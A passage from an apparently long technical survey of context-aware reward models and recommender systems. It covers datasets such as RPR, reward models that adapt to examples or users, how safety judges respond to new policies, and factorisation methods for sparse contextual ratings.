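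Measuring the first kind of error requires examples in which the context determines the preference, and these were scarce in 2024. Every comparison in the Preference Bench dataset comes with a criterion, but Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, got 89.4% of the comparisons right without the criterion and 91.5% with it.

Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversals (RPR), using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good answers, one better under each criterion. It drew the criteria from 40 categories, such as tone, scientific rigour and humour. They told it to avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. GPT-4 Turbo then checked its own proposals, with a warning that most would be faulty, and about 32,000 pairs passed.

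GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario of up to 100 words for each criterion, implying the criterion without stating it. After another round of checks, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer has more on nutrition and history, which suits a student's project for a nutrition class, while the second has more on sales and supply chains, which suits a business competition.

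To check the labels, Pitis and colleagues judged 100 comparisons based on criteria and 100 based on scenarios without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. This shows that the labels are clear, at least to the people who designed the dataset, but real students might choose different essays.

The context-aware reward model (CARM) is Mistral RM trained further on about 20,000 RPR examples and 13,000 ordinary comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right. Multifaceted Bench is a separate dataset in which the context is a system prompt.

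| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| CARM | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

The no-context column is a context-free control, the same test with the context removed. Every pair appears twice, once with each response preferred, so a model that can't see the context can only guess, and any accuracy above 50% comes from reading the context. Scenarios were harder than criteria, presumably because the model had to infer what mattered in them. CARM's RPR scores overstate how well it generalizes, since its training examples came from the same process as the test. Its 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that it generalizes.

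The gain on real conversations was much smaller. Chatbot Arena records which of two answers a user chose but not the user's situation, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a context from the prompt and the two answers. With this context, CARM's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, but the context it wrote could then reveal that choice. The small gain without the user's choice suggests that, on real data, inferring the situation may be harder than judging the answers once the situation is known.

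### Instructions that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tried two instructions that should clearly change the ratings of a model that takes context into account. The first said that everyone was playing a game of nonsense and that the ratings should be random, so a model that followed it would agree with the original labels 50% of the time. The second asked for bad examples and said poor answers should get higher ratings, so a model that followed it would rarely agree with the labels.

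On Preference Bench, Mistral RM still agreed with 81% of the labels under the nonsense instruction and 51% under the bad-example instruction. The request for bad examples had little effect on the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct, which agreed with 86.5% of the labels, compared with 88.3% without an instruction. CARM did better, with 54% agreement under the nonsense instruction and 29% under the bad-example instruction, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 49% and 31%. But CARM agreed with 91% of the labels without any instruction, so reversing every verdict would have lowered its agreement to 9%. On Chatbot Arena, CARM agreed with 52% of users' choices even when it was supposed to favour the worse answer.

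Developers would seldom make such odd requests. These requests matter because a model can score well on RPR, where both answers are decent and one obviously fits the criterion, but still judge answers by general quality when the context conflicts with it.

A last experiment tested whether a single description could cover many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test set as five invented users would, each with a written profile. It then tried to infer each profile from some of that user's choices, and CARM used the inferred profile to predict the rest. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from 2 choices, 69.6% from 8 and 76.2% from 32. The true profile gave 80.3%, so a profile inferred from 32 choices achieved about 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave.

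With 32 choices, accuracy rose from 31% to 76% for one user whose tastes ran against CARM's defaults, but only from 53% to 60.5% for another. Real people may be harder to predict, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from those choices. A profile also describes lasting tastes, which should guide only some answers. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether assistants apply a preference only when they should, by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same.

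### Learning the criterion from examples

All these results are from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. By 2026, researchers were also trying reward models that take a few comparisons as input and infer the criterion they share. The weights of these in-context reward models stay fixed, whereas low-rank user models, which also learn from a few comparisons, fit a short list of weights to each person.

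Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model of this kind. For each answer, it outputs a utility u and a confidence s. The utilities give the usual Bradley–Terry probability, μ = σ(u₁ − u₂), and the confidences determine how tightly a distribution of possible probabilities clusters around μ. Training rewards the model for putting a high probability on the chosen answer, but penalises it for moving far from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so it shrinks as the examples accumulate. The best value of μ is then

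μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, this probability is 0.92 for one example and 0.99 for eight. The ideal model's probability never reaches 1, and it is lowest when there are the fewest examples. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no such limit, because widening the score gap in favour of the chosen answer always reduces the loss.

On RM-Bench, a test covering chat, safety, code and mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the approach gains little accuracy on a standard test. Its main benefit is that the same model can follow a different standard. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples to favour harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed standard in up to 89% of cases.

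The model could also follow a mixture of original and reversed examples. Hong and colleagues reversed anywhere from none to all of the examples and measured the share of the model's verdicts on moral dilemmas that followed the reversed standard. With 64 examples, that share differed from the share of reversed examples by 7.6 percentage points on average. The penalty was crucial for this. In a similar test on safety data with 32 examples, the average error was 26 points for an in-context model trained with the ordinary loss, 25 for the new model without the penalty, and 10 for the new model with it.

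Reward models responded much less to their examples in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, where swapping the labels on a user's past choices changed only 14% of previously correct predictions. On one dataset, adding the past choices raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%, which suggests the models had memorised something other than the user's preferences.

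The two findings may be compatible. Hong and colleagues used larger models and a different training loss. Reversing a set of safety labels also gives a clear opposite rule, which may be a much stronger signal than reversing one simulated user's choices among mostly acceptable answers.

The remedy in *Using Context Is Not Enough* is to write each past choice into a small part of the model's weights, W, before scoring new answers:

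W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a learned direction linked to higher reward, and η sets the size of the step. A new answer that resembles the user's earlier choices gets a higher score. In the simplified one-block model used for the proof, reversing all the labels exactly reverses the sign of the adjustment. For example, if the score gap between two new answers is +0.5 and the history adds 1.0, the gap becomes +1.5, or −0.5 with the labels reversed. A larger initial gap, such as +2, would still be positive after the reversal, at +1.

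This method changed 78% of predictions when the labels were reversed. It also improved accuracy, shown here in percent for a model with half a billion parameters on three sets of simulated users:

| Use of the user's past choices | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| In the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Written into the weights | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

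The experiment looked at differences between users. Judging from how the method works, the same update could presumably use comparisons from one setting, such as past workshops for teenagers.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* adds another signal, the time a person takes to choose. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. A standard model of decision-making treats a choice as evidence that accumulates, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary. In that model,

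gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. If the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the share of people choosing the better answer rises only from 88% to 98%, but the average response time falls by 37%. Response time therefore helps to distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one.

The paper argues that in-context learning from choices alone must fail for some new people, however many examples the model sees. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, which averages the examples and applies a fixed linear rule to the average. No linear rule can fit everyone, because the true relation between choices and preferences is curved. The proof doesn't show that choices lack the needed information, since under the Bradley–Terry model a person's choice probabilities determine the differences between the values they place on the options. However,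 GPT-2, a full language model released in 2019, had a similar weakness in the experiments.

Response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88% on simulated people unlike those in training, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, on people like those in training. The paper also used real data from 42 people who chose between gambles over snacks. With 16 example choices from a new group of people, accuracy rose from 63% to 70.5%. Response times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, where a slow choice may just mean the answers were long.

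### Safety judges that keep their own standards

A judge model can also fail to apply a written standard it has been given. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges of whether a user's request was safe. They measured how often the verdict changed in response to new facts about the request (sensitivity) and to a new safety policy (steerability).

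On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F-measure by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms.

Giving the judges a new policy changed their verdicts much less than it should have. One new policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. On the multilingual prompts, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. The judges applied the original policy about as accurately without seeing it as with it, so a developer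 who tested only that policy might wrongly conclude that they were following it.

This is the first kind of error in the bound from Pitis and colleagues. The judge is given the right context and doesn't have to infer it, but still misapplies the standard.

Two further tests suggest that the judges understood the instructions. Most of them correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although some, including the Claude models, got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the prompts were dangerous by ordinary standards. In the second test, Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions in the altered policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". Steerability more than doubled but still fell short of what the policies required. The judges apparently learned a meaning of "unsafe" in training that a written definition only partly overrides.

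Some of this rigidity may be deliberate, since a judge that accepts any definition of safety is easy to misuse. Developers have less reason to train in a fixed standard for tone or level of detail, so the results may overstate how rigid judges are about those. Steerability also had no consistent relationship with accuracy or sensitivity, so a high score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will follow an unusual policy. A developer who needs a judge to do so would have to test it on that policy.

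## Predicting preferences where a situation has little data

Even a judge that follows its instructions has to predict what people prefer in the situation those instructions describe, and developers seldom have many comparisons from any one situation. Recommender researchers have the same shortage, and they usually handle it by using ratings from one context to help predict ratings in another. Some reward models now use the same mathematics, but mostly to share data between people rather than between situations.

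### 66 conditions, 525 million situations

South Tyrol Suggests is a mobile app that recommends places to visit in the South Tyrol region of Italy. Braunhofer, Fernández-Tobías and Ricci, in *Parsimonious and Adaptive Contextual Information Acquisition in Recommender Systems*, list its 14 contextual factors, which include the weather (six conditions), the user's feeling (ten) and the goal of the trip (nine). The factors have 66 conditions in all. A complete situation takes one condition from each factor, so the number of situations is a product:

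6 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 10 × 2 × 9 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 524,880,000

Some of these situations never happen, such as snow in burning heat. But a million ratings, each from a different situation, would cover less than 0.2% of the total, even ignoring differences between users and places. Users also leave most factors blank when they rate a place, commonly specifying only two or three. A rating tagged just "sunny" and "with children" is compatible with 17.5 million situations.

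A new factor with four conditions adds only four to the number of conditions but multiplies the number of situations by four, leaving less data for each situation. Designers can reduce this problem by leaving out factors that don't affect preferences. They can also build predictions from data about individual conditions or groups of conditions, so the system doesn't need data on every combination.

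### Merging contexts

Ricci, in *Context Dependent Recommendations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the simplest example. If a recommender has too few ratings from Mondays, it can move up a hierarchy and use ratings from all weekdays. For a context t inside a broader group S, the prediction is

r̂(u, i, t) = r̂_S(u, i)

where an ordinary recommender computes r̂_S for user u and item i from the ratings in S. This assumes that people want the same things throughout S. If Ana watches short films from Monday to Thursday and long ones on Friday, merging the weekdays hides the difference.

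Ricci describes a 2005 experiment that used the reduction-based method to test how broad the groups should be. In it, 62 students gave 1,457 ratings to 202 films and reported when, where and with whom they had watched each one. Of the groups with more than 262 ratings (about a fifth of the training data), the method kept three: films seen in a cinema, films seen at the weekend, and films seen in a cinema at the weekend. Narrowing the cinema group to weekends helped, but the method dropped films seen in a cinema with friends because the recommender had a lower F-measure on that group than on cinema films in general.

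For films outside the three groups, the system used all the ratings. Ricci argues that this combination can never do worse than ignoring context. That is true on the data used to choose the groups, but a group whose ratings predicted slightly better than the full set on old data could still predict worse on new data.

### Tensor factorisation

With context added, the table of ratings becomes a tensor, a block of numbers with three or more dimensions. Karatzoglou and colleagues extended matrix factorisation to tensors in 2010 by learning a list of latent factors for each contextual condition as well as for each user and item. With one contextual factor, the prediction is

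r̂(u, i, c) = Σ S_abd · p_ua · q_ib · z_cd, summing over a, b and d

Here p, q and z are the lists for the user, the item and the condition. S is a shared set of weights, called the core, with one weight for each combination of an entry from p, an entry from q and an entry from z. The method assumes that a few patterns explain most of the tensor.

A simpler version has no core and multiplies only entries in the same position:

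r̂(u, i, c) = Σ p_uf · q_if · z_cf, summing over f

Suppose Ana's list is (1, 2), Ben's is (2, 0.5) and a cartoon's is (1, 1). If the list for "alone" is (1, 0.5) and the list for "with children" is (0.5, 1.5), Ana's predicted rating of the cartoon rises from 2.0 alone to 3.5 with children, while Ben's falls from 2.25 to 1.75. The model can therefore represent a context that affects two people in opposite ways.

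Rendle, Gantner and colleagues (2011) point out that the complexity of the version with a core grows exponentially with the number of contextual factors. CoMoDa, a film dataset that Braunhofer and colleagues used, has 12 factors, so the core has 14 dimensions once users and films are included. Even with lists of two numbers, the core needs 2¹⁴ = 16,384 weights, but CoMoDa has only 2,098 ratings. With lists of five numbers, it needs 6.1 billion. Other decompositions need fewer weights, and *Weighted Tensor Decompositions for Context-aware Collaborative Filtering* (2023) compares many of them by complexity, scalability and the patterns they can represent.

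### One adjustment per condition

Context-aware matrix factorisation, which Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci introduced in 2011, gives up most of that flexibility. It starts with an ordinary prediction and adds an adjustment for each condition:

r̂ = v_u · q_i + r̄_i + b_u + Σ b(c_j)

The first term measures how well the user's latent factors match the item's. r̄_i is the item's average rating, b_u is the user's tendency to rate high or low, and b(c_j) is the adjustment for condition c_j. If a user leaves a contextual factor blank, its adjustment is zero, so the model can still learn from incomplete records.

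The method has three forms, which differ in how finely they define the adjustment:

- **One per condition, b(c_j).** Children change the rating of every film by the same amount.
- **One per condition and category, b(g, c_j).** Children lower the ratings of all horror films by one amount and raise those of all cartoons by another.
- **One per condition and item, b(i, c_j).** Children affect each film differently.

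CoMoDa has 49 conditions and 1,189 films. Each of its 2,098 ratings can have up to 12 conditions, one per factor, so the dataset has at most 25,176 observations of a condition. The table assumes ten genres, with one per film.

| Form | Adjustments to learn | Average observations for each |
|---|---|---|
| Per condition | 49 | 514 |
| Per condition and genre | 490 | 51 |
| Per condition and film | 58,261 | 0.4 |

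In the finest form, at least 57% of the adjustments have no data. Most of the others must be based on one or two ratings, since the average film has fewer than two. If individual ratings vary around their expected value by about one star, an average of 51 ratings has a standard error of 0.14 stars. A single rating has an error of one star, which is probably more than the effect of most conditions. Training also penalises large adjustments to avoid overfitting, so the finest form would mostly predict as if there were no context.

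The coarsest form has plenty of data, but it can't change a recommendation. If watching with children lowers every film's predicted rating by 0.4, Ana's ranking stays the same. This form can make predicted ratings more accurate, but it would be useless in a reward model, where only the gap between two answers matters.

The form with categories is therefore a natural compromise if a condition has similar effects within a category and different effects between categories. Ricci reports some evidence of different effects from a study of music in cars, in which 59 people made 2,436 judgments of how a condition would influence their liking for a genre. Knowing the driving style helped a lot in predicting its influence for classical music (a normalised mutual information of 0.77, where 0 means no help), but hardly at all for hip-hop (0.05). With ten genres and eight factors, each figure rests on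 only about 30 judgments, so some of the difference could be chance.

The finest form is more promising for popular items, and item splitting is one way of using such fine detail selectively.

In all three forms, a condition has the same effect on every user. If watching with children lowers Ana's predicted rating of a horror film by 1.5 stars, it also lowers Ben's by 1.5 stars, even though his children may be teenagers.

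### Factorisation machines

A factorisation machine learns a short list of numbers for every user, item and condition, then adds up the matches between all pairs:

r̂ = w₀ + Σ w_j + Σ v_j · v_k

The first sum covers every feature present in the record, such as Ana, the cartoon, "weekend" and "with children", and the second covers every pair of them. w₀ is an overall baseline, w_j is the weight for feature j, and v_j is that feature's list of numbers. This formula is for features that are either present or absent. The general version multiplies each term by the features' values, so it can also handle numbers such as temperature.

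A factorisation machine's lists of numbers help when a combination has no data. If nobody has rated a documentary after watching it with grandparents, a model with a separate weight for that pair has nothing to learn the weight from. A factorisation machine learns the documentary's list from all its ratings and the grandparents' list from everything people have watched with grandparents, then multiplies the two. In *Factorization Machines*, Rendle (2010) attributed the failure of support vector machines, a standard prediction method, on very sparse data of this kind to unreliable parameters.

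With lists of ten numbers, CoMoDa's 49 conditions require 539 parameters, including the separate weights, compared with 58,261 for the finest adjustments. The calculation is also fast. A CoMoDa record has a user, a film and 12 conditions, which make 91 pairs, but the model doesn't have to go through them one by one:

Σ v_j · v_k = ½ ( |Σ v_j|² − Σ |v_j|² )

Computing the right side takes only one pass through the 14 lists. The computing time therefore grows linearly with the number of context variables, as Rendle and colleagues note.

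The price is that the model considers only pairs. For two films i and k, Ana's predicted gap is

gap = w_i − w_k + (v_i − v_k) · (v_Ana + Σ v_c)

The context shifts this gap by (v_i − v_k) · Σ v_c, which doesn't depend on Ana. Having children present therefore changes the gap between a cartoon and a thriller by the same amount for every user, though which film ranks higher can still differ because users start from different gaps. To represent Ana and Ben's opposite reactions to children, the model would need a term that combines the user, the film and the condition, as tensor factorisation has.

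Braunhofer and colleagues used a similar model for the South Tyrol app's researchers' problem of choosing which factors to ask about. It adds the lists for conditions such as mood and companion to the user's list, and the lists for conditions such as weather to the item's:

r̂ = (q_i + Σ x_a) · (p_u + Σ y_b) + r̄_i + b_u

Here x_a and y_b also include lists for ordinary attributes, such as a film's genre. If the weather is the same at two places, it adds the same amount to both scores, so this model can't learn that rain favours the museum over the lake. It can only learn that a place with rain is less attractive than one without. A condition on the user's side, such as "with children", does change the gap between the two scores.

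### Finding similar conditions

A hierarchy merges contexts that a designer thinks are alike, but two conditions with unrelated names may have the same effect on preferences. In 2013, Codina, Ricci and Ceccaroni proposed measuring similarity from the ratings. For each condition c and item i, the system calculates how far the ratings depart from an ordinary prediction:

effect(c, i) = Σ (r − r̂) / (n + β)

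n is the number of ratings of the item in that condition, and β is a constant that keeps the effect small when n is small. If β is 5, a single rating two stars above the prediction gives an effect of only 0.33. The effects of a condition on all items form a list, and the similarity of two conditions is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

Suppose watching with children changes the ratings of a cartoon, a thriller and a documentary by +1.0, −1.5 and −0.3. With grandparents, the changes are +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, and alone they are −0.2, +0.6 and +0.5. The similarity between watching with children and watching with grandparents is 0.93, and between watching with children and watching alone it is −0.85. When Ana wants a film to watch with the children, the system also uses ratings from people who watched with grandparents, and leaves out those from people who watched alone.

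Comparing conditions by their effects on ratings assumes that conditions that affect rated items similarly will also affect unrated items similarly. The method works best when each condition is common and only combinations of conditions are rare. If hardly anyone has watched a film with grandparents, the estimated effects of that condition are too uncertain to show which other conditions it resembles.

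### Sharing comparisons across people

Three methods from 2025 apply these ideas to reward models. In each, a person's reward depends on a few learned numbers, so the model can adapt to a new person from a handful of comparisons.

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, writes person i's reward as

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y)

R assigns several scores, called basis rewards, to an answer y to a prompt x. The person's weights on these scores, w_i, can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the experiments, R was a single learned layer on top of an existing reward model's internal representation, a list of 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns R and the weights together from many people's comparisons. For a new person, it keeps R fixed and learns only that person's weights.

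PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, uses nearly the same formula,

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y)

but the weights λ_i can be negative. PReF also chooses which pairs of answers to show a new person by looking for those on which its prediction is least certain. With 15 comparisons chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, stay closer to classic collaborative filtering. Their method builds a network that links each person to the answers that person chose or rejected. It then repeatedly updates each person's list of numbers, e_u, using the lists of linked answers, and each answer's list, e_r, using those of linked people. Information can therefore pass between two people who never judged the same pair. The match between the lists predicts how much person u will like answer r:

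s(u, r) = e_u · e_r

A new person's list is a weighted average of the lists of people who chose some of the same answers:

e_new = Σ a_u e_u, where a_u ∝ exp( (1/κ) Σ log σ(s(u, chosen) − s(u, rejected)) )

With κ = 1, each weight is proportional to the probability that an existing user would have made all the newcomer's choices. If Ana's predicted probabilities for three choices are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their product is 0.50. If Ben's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, their product is 0.06. The newcomer's list is therefore 89% Ana's and 11% Ben's. The network contains only answers that somebody has judged, so a language model learns to score new answers from their text. It uses the person's list to choose among eight small sets of additional parameters.

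The table shows accuracy in percent on new people, compared with a single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons.

| Method and data | Comparisons per new person | One model for all | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, simulated people with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| LoRe, summaries of Reddit posts, 100 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| LoRe, the same, 150 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
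| LoRe, PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| CoPL, two simulated groups | 8 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| CoPL, four simulated groups | 16 | 55.7 | 61.6 |

The simulated people in the first row were an easy case for LoRe, because Bose and colleagues created each of them as a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The PRISM result is more impressive because it comes from 643 real people. The Reddit data also came from real raters, but LoRe's advantage on it shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when both methods had more training data.

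PReF's main measure was how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the unadapted model. On simulated people, each with two of 14 possible traits, it won 77% of the time after 5 comparisons and 85% after 20. A rival method, in which a network reads the person's comparisons and infers a list of numbers from them, started at 78% but rose no higher than 80%.

PReF was also compared with written descriptions of preferences, using language models to imitate PRISM's participants. Prompts that the participants had written about how they wanted a chatbot to behave had a win rate of 62%, while PReF reached 77% after five comparisons. People's descriptions may therefore leave out preferences that their choices reveal, though language models made the choices in this test.

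Each of the 28 volunteers in PReF's test made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from, then judged 15 more pairs of answers. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The study didn't show volunteers answers tailored to somebody else, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

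PReF requires several people to judge the same pairs of answers, and most datasets don't have this overlap. PRISM lacks it, so the researchers added 50 simulated judgments for each prompt.

### From people to situations

None of these experiments varied the situation while keeping the person the same, so the gains in the table are evidence for sharing data across people only. The formulas could accommodate situations. By analogy with the model from Braunhofer and colleagues, a reward model could add weights for the setting to weights for the person:

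r(x, y) = (w_person + w_setting) · R(x, y)

With six basis rewards, the South Tyrol app's 66 conditions would need 396 weights. Six is plausible because PReF gained little from using more when it had 40 comparisons per person. If settings resemble people, 10 or 20 comparisons might be enough for a new setting. This is an inference that none of these studies measured.

The closest evidence comes from other methods. *JudgeProfile* learned new weights for datasets, not for situations. CARM, the context-aware reward model, made a gain on a separate dataset, which suggests that a reward model can apply what it learns in some situations to others. But CARM relies on the descriptions of situations and has no separate weights for each one.

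A factorisation machine normally starts with random numbers for "rainy" and "thunderstorm" and learns only from ratings that they are related. A language model has already learned from its training text that a safety workshop for teenagers resembles a talk to a class of fourteen-year-olds, so it can make a reasonable prediction about the talk even if all its comparisons come from the workshop.

Situations with similar descriptions can call for different answers. "A talk for teenagers about robbery charges" and "a talk about teenagers' robbery charges" share nearly all their words, but the second audience may be lawyers. Codina and colleagues' approach avoids confusing such situations by comparing their effects on preferences instead of their descriptions. A developer could similarly check whether raters in two settings choose the same kinds of answer before using one setting's comparisons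 for the other.

*CoPL* also shows that a system can learn someone's taste well and still judge new text poorly. When the network was tested on held-out pairs of answers it already contained, it predicted 85% of choices with two groups and 90% with four. The language model, which had to score unfamiliar answers, reached only 64% and 63%. Separate reward models for each group, trained with full knowledge of who belonged to it, did no better than 65%, so the limit was mainly the small language model. Choi and colleagues suggest that models with over 30 billion parameters might recognise subtler differences in style.

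### When a rare situation reverses a preference

Sharing data across situations is risky when a rare situation reverses a preference that holds in the common ones. Suppose a developer has comparisons from 100 situations. In 99 of them, an accurate answer scores 2 points higher than an inaccurate one, and a formal answer scores 1 point higher than a casual one. In the remaining one, the workshop for teenagers, accuracy is still worth 2 points, but the formal answer scores 1 point lower than the casual one.

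A single basis reward that gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for formality fits the 99 common situations perfectly. For the workshop, the weight that minimises the squared error is

(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 0.6

The predicted leads are then 1.2 points for accuracy and 0.6 for formality, so the model still ranks the formal answer higher. More comparisons from the workshop won't help as long as the basis reward stays fixed, because no single weight can both favour accuracy and penalise formality. A negative weight, which PReF would allow, makes the casual answer win, but also the inaccurate one.

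A second basis reward would solve the problem, but training only weakly favors learning it, because leaving it out adds squared error equal to about 0.6% of the table's total sum of squares. A developer who stops adding basis rewards once average accuracy levels off could easily stop before adding the one the workshop needs.

LoRe is also restricted to non-negative weights, so if every basis reward favours the formal answer, every mix of them does too. The averaging step for new people in *CoPL* has the same limitation, because if all the neighbours' lists favour an answer, so does their average. Neither can adapt to a new person, or to a new setting treated as one, whose preference goes against everything the system has already learned.

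Choi and colleagues found that reversals can barely show up in average accuracy even when they are common. With two equally large groups, a single reward model for everyone scored 61.8% on people it had seen in training, only two points below the personalised one. But it was right 74.5% of the time when the groups agreed and 49.9% when they disagreed, which is no better than chance. If one group made up 1% of people instead of 50%, the same failure would hardly affect the average.

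Once a developer suspects a particular situation, detecting a reversal this large takes only a few comparisons. Raters in the workshop would choose the formal answer in about 15 of 20 comparisons if they had the same preferences as everyone else, and in about 5 if their preference were reversed. The developer could then add a correction for that situation and keep the shared scores for everything else, much as item splitting does for a beach that people like only in summer. Finding the situations worth checking is harder, since 20 comparisons for each of the South Tyrol app's situations would come to more than ten billion.

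## Deciding which parts of the situation matter

Recording fewer factors is one way to shrink the problem. If only the weather, the companion and the distance mattered, the South Tyrol app's 525 million situations would fall to 6 × 5 × 2 = 60. But someone has to find out which factors matter, and researchers had often just assumed they knew. In *Context Relevance Assessment for Recommender Systems*, Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci (2011) complained that attempts to show that context had an influence had often failed, or had succeeded only with features "obviously correlated with the rating to be predicted". The item-splitting data contained one such feature, how warmly a student would recommend the film to a friend.

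### Asking people directly

Baltrunas and colleagues started with a survey, which takes much less effort than collecting ratings in every situation. They asked 33 people, mostly from computer science departments, about visiting places in and around Bolzano in Italy. Each question combined a type of place with one contextual condition. For example, a participant considering a spa was asked to imagine a cold day and say whether this made a visit more likely, less likely or neither. The 1,524 answers covered 14 factors and ten types of place. People tend to exaggerate the importance of a situation they only imagine, so the researchers asked whether a condition had an influence, not by how many stars it would change a rating.

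To rank the factors, the researchers measured how much knowing the condition helps to predict the answer. The uncertainty of a set of answers is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if two answers are equally common. For a factor C and a type of place T, the measure is

U = ( H(I | T) − H(I | C, T) ) / H(I | T)

where I is the answer. This is normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty that disappears once the condition is known.

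Suppose sunny and rainy days are equally common, and 80% of people are inclined to visit a castle when it is sunny but only 20% when it rains. Overall, half are inclined to visit, so the entropy is 1. Within each kind of weather the split is 80 to 20, so the entropy is 0.72. U is therefore (1 − 0.72) / 1 = 0.28, which shows that U can be fairly low even for a factor that reverses what most people want.

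U can also be 0 for a factor that matters to everybody. Suppose visiting with children makes half of the participants keener on a museum and the other half less keen, and visiting alone does the opposite. The answers then split evenly under both conditions, so U is 0 for the companion factor. U detects factors that push most people in the same direction.

Distance, the time available, crowdedness and knowledge of the area ranked high for most types of place. Transport, the goal of the trip and the day of the week usually ranked low. The longer account of the project, by Baltrunas, Ludwig and colleagues (2011), in *Context relevance assessment and exploitation in mobile recommender systems*, gives the values of U, and they vary a lot between types of place:

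| Type of place | Distance | Crowdedness | Weather | Day of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Museum | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Spa | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Walking path | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Music event | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Cycling | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Some of these results make sense. Cyclists presumably don't mind distance, and weather matters less for a concert than for a bicycle ride. But 1,524 answers across 14 factors and ten types of place average only about 11 per value of U. Distance has only two conditions, near and far, so each of its values probably rests on about six answers. Small samples also push U upwards. With one answer per condition, the condition fully determines the answer, so U is 1 unless all the answers are the same. The high values for distance are still believable because U was 1.00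 for five of the ten types of place. A single value, such as the 0.67 for music events and the day of the week, is only weak evidence.

Baltrunas and colleagues used the survey to plan a second round, in which 20 people rated 20 places with and without a stated condition. Factors with a higher U appeared more often. They then built a mobile guide from the ratings, and 85% of its test users preferred it to a version that ignored context. This suggests that the method picked some useful factors, although the test didn't compare the guide with one built on factors chosen another way.

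### Testing factors against ratings

Once ratings exist, a designer can check whether they differ between conditions. Odić, Tkalčič and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of the Context Relevancy on Ratings Prediction in a Movie-Recommender System*, did this with 1,465 ratings that 84 people had given to 191 films, apparently the same collection that Baltrunas and Ricci used for item splitting. They compared three statistical tests, each of which starts by supposing that the factor and the ratings are unrelated:

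- **Kruskal–Wallis** ranks all the ratings and checks whether some conditions have higher ranks than others. It needs the ratings to be about equally spread out under each condition.
- **Pearson's chi-squared** counts how often each rating occurs under each condition and compares the counts with those expected by chance. It is unreliable when many of the expected counts are below five.
- **Freeman–Halton** uses the same table of counts but calculates the exact probability of a table at least as unusual as the observed one, so it also works on small samples.

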